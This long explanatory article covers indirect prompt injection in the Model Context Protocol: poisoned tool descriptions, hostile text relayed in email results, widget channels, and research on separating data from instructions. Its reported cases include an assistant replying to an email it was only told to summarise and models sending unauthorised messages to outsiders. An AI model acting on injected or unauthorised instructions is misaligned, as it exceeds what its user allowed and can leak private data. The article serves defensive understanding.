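# Prompt injection through tool results and interface widgets in the Model Context Protocol

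## How a tool's answer reaches the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. With it, a chat program can search a mailbox, look up a customer record or open a shared file, and pass what it finds to the large language model that writes its replies. Much of what it finds is text written by people the user has never met. If that text contains instructions, the model may follow them as though the user had given them.

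David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Anthropic released it in November 2024. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, said that every new data source needed its own custom connector and that one shared protocol would replace them all. Anthropic supplied ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits above 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since automated build systems also download packages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also called MCP the de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper mostly about the protocol's security gaps.

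### Hosts, clients and servers

The user sees only the host, the chat program or code editor that runs the model and keeps the conversation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data. One server might handle mail and another a company's database, and each may run on the user's own machine or on somebody else's. Inside the host, a separate component called a client handles the traffic with each server. (Security papers often use "client" to mean the whole host.) Since January 2026, an official extension to the Model Context Protocol (2026) has let servers supply widgets, which are interactive panels that the host shows inside the conversation.

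According to the Model Context Protocol architecture documents, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and sends each server only what it needs, so the mail server need not receive what the user asked the calendar. The protocol does not similarly separate the results that servers return, and the host can gather them all in the context window, which is the whole sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model reads before it produces its next output. The Model Context Protocol overview says that the protocol does not dictate how applications use language models or manage the context that servers provide, so the host decides how to combine the results.

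### A tool call, step by step

In the version of the specification dated 28 July 2026, a tool call runs as follows.

1. The client asks its server for a list of tools. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts.
2. The host merges the lists from all connected servers and gives them to the model together with the conversation.
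3. The model produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs to use.
4. The client sends the call to the right server, which does the work and returns a tool result.
5. The host adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model now answers, or calls another tool, and the loop continues.

The model only writes a request, and the host's ordinary code acts on it, perhaps after asking the user. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose which to use based on its own reading of the situation. The contents of the context window at step 3 therefore strongly influence which action comes next.

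OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the same loop from the model maker's side. According to the guide, at step 5 the developer sends the model the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's own call and the tool's output. The model therefore reads the result as the newest part of one long text.

Until July 2026, a client and a server opened their connection with a handshake and could maintain a session. The new version of the protocol removed both (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, is now supposed to return an identifier in its tool result, which the model copies into its next call. Legitimate work therefore depends on the model using information from tool results, so a host cannot tell its model to disregard everything in them.

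### What the model reads when someone asks for an email summary

In a harmless case, a user has connected a mail server and a calendar server and types "summarise my unread email". The unread messages are a notice from a colleague who has moved a meeting, a newsletter from a shop, and a request from a stranger for a price quotation. If the host runs on Claude, Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the order of the opening material (the first four rows below), and the order of the rest follows from the loop.

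| Order | Text in the context window | Who wrote it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A line telling the model that it has tools, and instructions for formatting a call | Anthropic |
| 2 | Names, descriptions and input schemas of the mail tools and the calendar tools | The developers of the two servers |
| 3 | The system prompt: the host's standing instructions to the model | The host's developer |
| 4 | Tool configuration | Anthropic's software, from the host developer's settings |
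| 5 | "Summarise my unread email" | The user |
| 6 | A call to the tool that lists unread messages | The model |
| 7 | The result: senders' names and subject lines | The three senders, inside a layout by the mail server's developer |
| 8 | Calls to the tool that opens a message | The model |
| 9 | The results: the full text of the messages | The three senders, and anyone they quote |
| 10 | The summary | The model |

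Nine parties, counting the model, have written text in this window, and the user wrote only four words of it. The calendar tools take up room although nobody asked about the calendar. Some hosts avoid this. OpenAI's newer models can search for tools and load a definition only when they need it, which shortens row 2 and moves part of it later in the sequence. Row 9 may include text by more authors than it seems to, because people forward emails and leave old replies at the bottom. If the user asks for a reply to the colleague after the summary appears, the host will normally send the whole sequence again, including the stranger's message.

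### The parts of a tool result

An email body is plain text, which is the simplest case. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the relevant chapter of the July specification, a result may contain several kinds of content side by side:

- text;
- images and audio, as encoded data with a note of the format;
- resource links, which give the address of a file that the client can fetch later, with a name and often a description;
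- embedded resources, which carry a file's contents inside the result.

A mail server might return a scanned invoice as an image and an attached contract as an embedded resource. Any of these formats can carry text to the model. A model that can read images can read the writing in them, and even a link has a name and description, which are free text.

A server can also return structured content, meaning data in labelled fields, which suits database records better than prose does. The tool's developer may publish an output schema, and the data must then conform to it. This protects some fields, such as a temperature that must be a number, but a field that accepts any string, such as an email's subject line, can still contain any sentence. For compatibility with older clients, the specification also recommends that a server returning structured content include the same data as plain text.

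Errors come in two forms. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist, and clients *may* pass it to the model. A tool execution error means that the request was well formed but the tool could not complete it, for instance because an outside service failed or a travel date was in the past. The server returns this error as an ordinary tool result with an error flag, and clients *should* pass it to the model so that the model can correct its inputs and try again. ("Should" in such specifications marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason.) Under this recommendation, clients give the model text from the server specifically to change what the model does next.

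A server can also reply that it needs more input, such as a user name, before it can finish. The client then repeats the call with that input.

Every item of content can carry three optional labels: "audience", which gives the intended reader, either the user or the assistant (the model); "priority", a number from 0 to 1; and the date of the latest change. An audience of "user" doesn't guarantee that the model won't see the text. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), the chapter that defines the labels, describes them as hints about how to use or display content. Clients *can* filter by them, but a host that ignores them breaks no rule. The server sets the labels, and none of them records who wrote the text, so the colleague's note and the stranger's enquiry could arrive with identical labels.

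Tools have a separate set of labels, called annotations. One of these, `openWorldHint`, marks a tool that deals with outside parties, and a careful host could scrutinise that tool's output more closely. But the annotation applies to the whole tool, so it cannot pick out one suspect message among fifty. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the protocol's maintainers acknowledged that an untrusted server can supply false annotations, and that no annotation makes a model resist instructions it reads in a calendar event. Their working group had not yet decided whether results, as well as tools, should carry annotations.

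### Indirect prompt injection

The software developer and blogger Simon Willison coined the older term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named it after SQL injection, an attack in which text entered on a website runs as a database command. Both attacks work because trusted and untrusted material are mixed in one stream. Many people, however, have come to use "prompt injection" to mean a user persuading a chatbot to break its own rules.

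*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks by someone other than the user. The attacker places instructions in content that a model will read on the user's behalf, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieving outside material for a model blurs the line between data and instructions, which makes processing a retrieved page comparable to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. They listed web pages, emails to a personal assistant model and text inside images as possible carriers. They also outlined an attack in which an assistant reads instructions in an email, looks up personal data and emails it out.

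Greshake and colleagues published their paper in February 2023, twenty-one months before MCP existed. The systems it tested are several generations old, so it is out of date as evidence about current models, but its account of the mechanism has held up much better. An MCP tool result is retrieved data in the sense that Greshake and colleagues meant, and MCP has made retrieval routine.

### Where hostile text comes from

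Hostile text can come from a malicious server, a poisoned tool description, or a stranger whose words a legitimate server passes on. These sources overlap a little but call for different precautions, and much of the writing about MCP security does not distinguish between them.

A malicious server is an attacker's program that the user has installed, perhaps from a public registry, and the attacker controls everything it sends. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) assume such an attacker, who can alter tool descriptions, input schemas and results but not the system prompt, the user's messages or the model. They examined twelve frameworks, which are software libraries for building AI agents, and found that none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Descriptions, schemas and results all enter the context window verbatim.

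Tool poisoning is a narrower term for malicious instructions in a tool's description, as distinct from its results. The attacker is usually the author of a malicious server, but could also be someone who tampers with an honest one. In the email example, the poisoned description would be in row 2, ahead of the user's request, and the model would receive it in every conversation for which the host loads that tool. It can therefore steer the model even if the model never calls the tool, according to *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026). The NSA's guidance includes a demonstration with the messaging service WhatsApp, in which a malicious server's tool descriptions led the host to expose messages that it had obtained through a second, trustworthy server. The malicious server had offered a harmless description at installation and changed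 it afterwards, so a user who read the original description would not have found the malicious instructions.

A server can also relay a stranger's instructions when none of the software is malicious. A mail server, working as its developer intended, fetches the user's messages and returns them unaltered, including one in which the sender has written instructions. The attacker needs only the user's email address and does not have to install or publish anything. Installing only trusted servers does not prevent this, and an audit of the server's code would find nothing to fix. Support tickets, shared documents and comments on public software projects can carry instructions in the same way. This is the situation that Greshake and colleagues described, applied to MCP. It is the hardest of the three to avoid, because the reason for connecting a mailbox is to read what other people have written.

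A success rate for attacks through the protocol's own fields is weak evidence about attacks through outside data, and vice versa. Of the 45 attack scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli ran, 26 target the description field, partly because it is the only entry point that every framework they tested exposes. They contrast their attacker, who works through the protocol's fields, with the earlier work of Greshake and colleagues, which concerned arbitrary outside data. Models may be more likely to follow text in a tool's description, which is there to instruct them, than text in the body of an email, or some models may do the opposite. Settling this requires tests that place hostile text where an honest server would put it.

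### When an injected instruction can steal data

According to Willison, a hostile instruction in the context window can lead to data theft only if the AI agent has all three of these capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content contains the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external channel is used to send that data out, a step that security engineers call exfiltration.

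An inbox supplies two of them at once, because its messages are private and anyone can add to them. In the email example, a hostile message cannot cause data to be sent out if the mail server can only read, the calendar server can only display appointments, and the host has no outward channel of its own. That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Besides tools that send email, Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click.

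MCP makes it easy to complete the set by accident, because users add servers one at a time, each for a sensible reason, and nobody reviews the combination. The maintainers accept this. Their March post on the Model Context Protocol blog described the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server", and observed that whether a tool for searching email is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. Sometimes, though, a single server is enough. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish changes.

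The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still give its user a false summary, one of the harms that Greshake and colleagues listed, or delete the user's messages if it has permission. Even when all three capabilities are present, an attack succeeds only if the model treats the untrusted text as an instruction.

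## Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Most attacks through tool results would fail if a model acted on what the user wrote and treated everything a tool returns as information only. Developers can train a model towards this behaviour, but nothing in the design of an ordinary language model enforces it.

### One sequence of tokens

The rows of the email table are separate only in the host's records. Before each run, software joins them end to end into what Willison describes as text "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

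The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) bases a formal argument on this step. An ordinary model has one embedding table, so the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or a stranger did. The model also receives each token's position, but the position does not show who wrote the token. Vocabulary also does little to distinguish system prompts from user text. Pant and colleagues compared published and leaked system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the model family, 62 to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the users' text.

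From then on, the texts mix through a mechanism called attention, which in each layer of the model updates the numbers at every position with a weighted sum of information from the sequence so far. When the model is about to begin either a summary or a tool call, the position where it writes next draws on both the user's request and the stranger's message through the same sum. If the model gave the whole message zero weight, the stranger could not influence that choice, but the model could not summarise the message either.

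### Role markers

Model makers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's turn or a tool result begins and ends. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. One weakness, as Pant and colleagues point out, is that the markers belong to the same vocabulary as everything else, so outside text can include a forged copy. A host can prevent this forgery by encoding any copy it finds as ordinary characters.

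Genuine markers are weak too. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the effect of role markers inside four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They wrapped each of a set of web passages in the markers for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal state. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took 200 real conversations and wrapped the users' messages in the markers for tool results. The classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88%, depending on the model, and the tool role at most 20%. These models internally represented text that sounded like a user's as a user's, even when it was marked as a tool result. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters,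 and nobody outside the companies that build the leading closed models can run the same test on them.

A model therefore learns to obey the right source, partly from deliberate training in ranking sources and partly, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), from ordinary conversation data in which assistants nearly always obey system prompts. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how reliable this tendency is by scoring almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. They gave the models harmless tasks containing incompatible instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data field, and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When both instructions were in one message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23 to 63% did. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning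 mode off, followed the user's instruction over a conflicting one in a tool result just 53% of the time. The tool in these tasks returned configuration settings, which a model has some reason to respect, so a model might follow a stray instruction in an email less often. At most 3% of the replies that followed either instruction flagged the conflict or hedged.

A model can rank its sources correctly and still write a response that violates the ranking. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into stages: identifying the instructions and their sources, resolving any conflict by rank, and applying that decision in the response. Some models failed at the last stage after reasoning correctly about which source should take priority.

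### A sentence addressed to the assistant

Suppose the stranger adds a sentence to the request for a price quotation, asking the assistant to copy something from another message into a reply. The sentence is ordinary prose with no special characters, and the mail server returns it in the same field as the rest of the message. The colleague's note may also contain a request, such as to confirm the new meeting time. A good summary should report both requests, so the model has to understand them, and that understanding also enables it to carry them out. The outcome depends on whether the model treats the stranger's added sentence as something to tell the user about or as its next task.

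A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They told the model to summarise the emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

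An instruction can look like ordinary text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause was a claim that the assistant already had authority to act, and in the other it was a neutral request. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard because neither version contained the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise.

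Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also kept the emails fixed and changed the user's request. The assistant was supposed to reply if the user had asked it to answer the mail, but not if the user had asked only for a summary. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B replied in over 97% of the cases where it should have, and in 50 to 54% of those where it should not have. Because the right action depended on the request, it could not be determined from the email alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections along nine dimensions, likewise finds that some of them require knowledge of the task or the system. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several inputs that each look harmless alone.

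### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases using the language SQL. The attack works when a program pastes a visitor's text into a query, and characters in that text end the intended value and begin a new command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with a blank for the visitor's text. The database parses the query's structure before filling in the blank, so it treats the text only as a value. If a visitor types a database command into the name field, the database looks for a customer with that name.

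In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C called comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database processes instructions and data differently, whereas in a language model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training the model to favour instructions, or marking some passages as data, tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C also warned against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit.

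David C proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make a language model less likely to be tricked and limit the damage.

The parameterised query also works because a database can look up a customer's name without interpreting it. A mail assistant has to interpret the message, so the host has no placeholder to put it in that the model would leave uninterpreted.

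Pant and colleagues instead compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, in which an attacker's data overwrites a program's memory and the machine runs it as code. Containing that flaw took about three decades of layered defences, including processors that block the execution of memory marked as data. The analogy is not part of their proof, but it suggests a different hope from David C's, that someone might build the distinction between data and instructions into the model itself.

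### Measuring the separation

To know whether a change helps, researchers need a measure. Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data, whose output is a probability distribution over replies. Take a task *s*, data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

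D measures how much two distributions differ, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. The first distribution comes from putting the probe in the data, where the model should only process it. The second comes from putting it among the instructions, where the model should obey it. A model that joined its instructions and data into one input would respond identically in both cases and score zero.

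Nobody can compute this exactly, because there are too many possible replies. Zverev and colleagues therefore built SEP, a dataset of 9,160 items, each with a "witness", a word that appears in the reply only if the model carried out the probe. In one item, the task is to judge the tone of a comment about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what people call a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has answered the question. The practical score is the share of items where the model does not carry out the probe when it is in the data, counting only items where the model carries out the same probe when it is in the instructions. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model carries out when they are in the instructions.

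| Model | Separation: plain | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | not tested | 83.3% | 96.6% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | not tested | 79.2% | 83.2% | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
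| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Average of the seven open models tested | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

More capable models were not better at separating data from instructions. GPT-4 scored far below GPT-3.5 until it had a prompt stating which part was data, perhaps because a stronger model can do the task and also answer the probe. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, raised separation in the open models but made them worse at obeying instructions they should obey. GPT-4's score of 95.3% needs a qualification because GPT-4 also generated much of the dataset. Even with that score, it obeyed hundreds of probes in the data.

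The models tested are old, and their plain scores understate what they could do because Zverev and colleagues put the data in the user's turn, where a chat model should normally follow requests. None of the items involved a tool result. The lasting contribution is the definition, which later work has used to test changes to the models themselves.

### Marking data inside the model

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding step. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The same word therefore has one embedding as an instruction and another as data. The application chooses between them based on where the text came from, so someone who writes outside text cannot forge the instruction embedding.

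After ordinary fine-tuning with no security examples, separation was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in comparison models that had markers and an explanatory prompt, mostly without loss of utility. Injections succeeded less often, but some still worked. To check that the rotation was responsible, the team restored the probe tokens' ordinary embeddings, and the model then obeyed nearly twice as many probes. The tests covered only single exchanges, each with one instruction and one piece of data.

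*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moves the intervention to the model's attention. A model has many attention "heads", each of which assigns its own weights to the tokens it reads. The host labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template, and each head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each label. The model multiplies each token's weight by the gate for its label, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If a head would have divided its attention equally between the user's request and an email, a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email would raise the request's share to about 91%. Other heads can keep their gates near 1 and still read the email's content. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this method requires training only 46,080 numbers.

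The gates helped even against attacks trained to defeat the model under test, reducing the success rate of one such kind from 95% on the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B to 3%. Attacks trained on a version with a different defence succeeded 97% of the time without the gates and 10% with them. But an attacker with full access to the model's internals could still reach a 50% success rate by using roughly three times as much computation. Shilov and colleagues also ran ASIDE on tasks that require tools. It completed 10% of them on one benchmark and almost none on three others, so its results on single exchanges do not carry over to the loop that an MCP host runs. They limit their own method to cases where outside content is meant purely as data.

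### Principle or training

Pant and colleagues say that a secure model's decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or store a memory should depend on what outside text means, never on its encoding. They argue that no ordinary model can guarantee this, even in principle.

If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, anyone guessing from the model's internal numbers which kind a text is will be wrong with a probability of at least ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of those numbers for trusted and untrusted text, and it runs from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only when there is no overlap. Outside text also reaches the model's decisions through attention, so the model has to rely on learned judgement to treat that text as data.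 It learns that judgement from a finite set of examples, but there are practically endless ways to encode the same content.

The result is narrower than the term "impossible" implies. Finite training cannot certify good behaviour on every encoding, but a given model need not fail on any of them. The overlap in the deeper layers is an assumption, supported by measurements on a single small Llama model. The property is also a poor measure of safety from injection, because a model that obeyed every command in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it. In a small experiment by Pant and colleagues, two models refused all five injections tried. The theorem does not apply to designs that keep trusted and untrusted text in separate pathways, block attention between them, or have a program outside the model authorise actions.

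There is also evidence that training matters a great deal. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score on SEP from 21% to 95%, and Shilov and colleagues report that leading models have become much harder to attack. Models may already have the information they need. The ASIDE team found that, inside models with ordinary embeddings, a simple classifier could reliably distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens after the first several layers. Ye and colleagues found the reverse with different text and markers, and the two results have not been reconciled. Ye and colleagues also think that models resist familiar attacks because they have memorised what attacks look like, which would explain why testers who adapt to the model keep getting through.

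Models of the ordinary design cannot, in principle, guarantee that they will tell data from instructions. Training has considerably reduced how often they fail, but an attacker who can send any number of emails needs only one failure.

### Instructions the user wants followed

Even a model that always knew who had written each sentence would have to decide which sentences to act on. Ignoring everything in tool results would make it much less useful. A user may ask the assistant to handle whatever a customer requests, and the tool error messages described earlier are meant to change what the model does next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the assistant should take it into account.

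Designers of injection detectors face the same difficulty. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that checks outside text against written rules, has to exempt harmless instructions that the user's task requires. It also exempts instructions from a source that the user has named. If the task is to read Alice's email, Alice's requests do not count as injections. Under that rule, a user who told the assistant to handle the stranger's enquiry would also have exempted the extra sentence.

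Even an honest email can include a request that the user has not authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for both an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, while GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of the threads. Clear instructions from the user help a lot, but people seldom state such limits in advance.

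Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a proof that does not depend on how the model works. It concerns two situations that look the same to the assistant after every check it can make. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. The assistant must act with the same probability *p* in both, so it carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. Lowering one error raises the other by the same amount. The same would be true of a human secretary. The proof does not show how often such pairs occur. That depends on the checks available, since the assistant could tell the two situations apart with a digital signature, a look at the company's records or a question to the user.

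### MCP's rules on sanitising and validating results

The Model Context Protocol specification's own remedy is that servers *must* sanitise tool outputs and clients *should* validate tool results before passing them to the model. Its chapter on tools does not explain what sanitising involves.

In web software, sanitising usually means removing or neutralising characters that another program would treat as code. A mail server can usefully do something similar, for example by stripping invisible characters and hidden text so that the model receives only what the user could see. This would not remove the stranger's extra sentence, which is visible prose. To remove it while leaving the colleague's request alone, the server would have to identify the stranger's request as illegitimate, and that depends on what the user asked for. The server is the party with the binding duty to sanitise, but under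 MCP's architecture it does not have access to the conversation, so it has the least information about what the user wants.

The host has more information than the model, but the check the specification describes in detail compares the tool's result with its output schema. For example, the schema for a mail tool might require the field "body" to be a string.

| Value of "body" | Outcome of the check |
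| --- | --- |
| The number 42 | Rejected, because it is not a string |
| The colleague's note about the meeting | Accepted |
| The stranger's enquiry, including the sentence addressed to the assistant | Accepted |

The schema check confirms a value's type but doesn't detect instructions in its text. A stricter schema can keep instructions out of some fields. For example, a support ticket's status can't contain an instruction if it must be either "open" or "closed". But the server's developer writes the schema, so a malicious server can easily return instructions that satisfy its own schema.

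*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) lists among the protocol's recurring vulnerabilities tools that return outside content without sanitising it. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. Syed writes that MCP has no binding security requirements. That is not literally true of the July specification, where "must" is binding, but a requirement to sanitise is hard to enforce when nobody has defined sanitising. Syed advises operators to treat any server that handles outsiders' content as exposed to injection and to restrict what it can do. This approach does not depend on the content having been sanitised.

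## What a widget can show and send back to the model

A host that supports widgets can display a tool result on the screen as well as pass it to the model. In the email example, the mail server might present the three unread messages as a small inbox, with buttons for opening and answering each one. The server's developer builds this widget, but most of the text in it comes from strangers. The widget can also send text to the model, so hostile instructions can reach the model through the widget as well as through the tool result.

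### From MCP-UI to MCP Apps

Widgets came to MCP through MCP-UI, an independent project by Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef that Shopify, Hugging Face and others adopted. OpenAI then released its Apps SDK, a kit for building interactive apps inside ChatGPT on top of MCP. According to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, the release drew attention and came four days after a summit where MCP-UI had struggled to win support. The MCP Apps specification dates the Apps SDK to November 2025, but Stytch's *Guide to authentication for the OpenAI Apps SDK* (2025) had described it by 8 October.

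The two systems used incompatible formats, so developers had to maintain a separate adapter for each. In November 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the MCP-UI team jointly proposed a common standard, MCP Apps (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It became stable on 26 January 2026 as the protocol's first official extension. The launch post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) listed Claude, the agent program Goose and a test edition of the code editor Visual Studio Code as already supporting it. ChatGPT was to follow that week, though OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists its support under February. ChatGPT still has its own functions beyond the standard, including some for file handling and payment, so a widget may be able to do more there than in another host.

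The new standard also changed how a widget reaches the host. An MCP-UI server sent the widget's page inside the tool result. *SEP-1865*, the specification of MCP Apps (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), requires servers to declare their pages in advance, partly because pages that arrive inside results are hard to review. It also postpones support for widgets that load an existing website from an outside address, partly for the same reason.

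### Declared pages and generated interfaces

With MCP Apps, a person or company writes the panel's code before the conversation starts. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes the interface during the conversation. If generation time is ignored, people overwhelmingly preferred the generated pages to the usual formatted text. Pages by human experts were better overall, but the generated ones were at least comparable in half the cases.

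The important difference for security is that the model writes a generated page after reading its context window, so nobody can inspect the page in advance. A hostile email in that window may influence the page's code as well as its wording, but it cannot alter a page that the mail server's developer has already written.

In A2UI, an agent sends a structured description of an interface, and the application builds the interface from components that its developers have registered in a catalogue. One of those components can be a frame containing a server's MCP App, so a single screen may combine a layout the model chose with a page the server declared.

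### From declaration to display

Suppose the mail server offers its inbox panel through a tool called "show inbox". Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes the life cycle of such a widget as follows.

1. The server lists its tools. The entry for "show inbox" includes the address of a template, an HTML page that usually has its scripts and styles bundled in. The server also declares which outside domains the page needs.
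2. The host may fetch the template now, before anyone has called the tool, in order to inspect it and keep a copy.
3. The user asks to see unread mail, and the model calls the tool. The host passes the call to the server and loads the template into a frame in the conversation.
4. The widget signals that it is ready. The host replies with the colour theme, language, time zone and available space.
5. The host sends the widget the inputs that the model wrote for the call, then the tool result. A script in the template puts the senders' names and subject lines into rows.
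6. The user clicks on things. In response, the widget can call tools, post a message in the conversation or update the model's context.
7. The host warns the widget that it is about to close, so that it can save its state, and removes it.

The inbox template doesn't change, but the data that fills it at step 5 depends on who has written to the user. Salomon and colleagues suggest that hosts search templates for obviously malicious patterns, compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and compare it with lists of approved or blocked pages. Hashing is useful against a server that changes its page after approval, the trick that the NSA's guidance demonstrated with tool descriptions. But the hash covers only the template, so it would not change if the stranger's hostile enquiry arrived after the host had approved the page.

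Even the code may be only partly visible to a reviewer, because a template can load further scripts from the domains its server has declared, and whoever controls those domains can change the scripts later without changing the template. The specification also makes review optional. OpenAI reviews plugins that developers submit for publication and checks their declared domains against what the widget does. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that OpenAI does not vet or certify custom apps that a company adds to its own workspace, though it does restrict their network access and moderate their tool calls.

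Sometimes the data passes through the model before it reaches the widget. OpenAI's developer guide *Add UI to your MCP server* recommends using one tool to fetch data and another to display it. The model reads the first tool's output and selects what to pass to the second. In the guide's example, a property service cannot filter homes by school zone, so the model picks out the suitable homes and passes their identifiers to the display tool.

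This is convenient, but a model that has followed an injected instruction after the first step can distort the second. The extent of the distortion depends on what the display tool accepts. If the tool takes identifiers and looks up the records itself, a misled model can leave out a home but cannot change its price. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dice game, the model passes the number rolled and could pass a different one.

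### The channels and who reads them

A tool result has three parts that matter for widgets, and a widget has three main ways to send something back.

| Channel | Path | Who reads it | In the inbox example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text content (`content`) | Server to host | The model and the widget | A sentence giving the number of unread messages |
| Structured content (`structuredContent`) | Server to host | The widget, and in ChatGPT also the model | Senders, subject lines and message bodies |
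| Hidden metadata (`_meta` in a result) | Server to host | The widget | Internal record numbers |
| `ui/message` | Widget to host | The model, which normally replies, and the user if the host displays it | A request to draft an answer to the second message |
| `ui/update-model-context` | Widget to host | The model, usually with the user's next message, and the user if the host displays it | Which message the user has selected |
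| `tools/call` | Widget to server, through the host | The server, whose answer goes back to the widget | A request to archive a message or load the next page |

The official documents disagree about whether the model sees structured content. The Model Context Protocol overview presents it as data for the interface, which a server can supply "without bloating the model's context". Salomon and colleagues state that hosts do not add it to that context. But OpenAI's *Reference* advises developers to keep structured content short because the model reads its values "verbatim".

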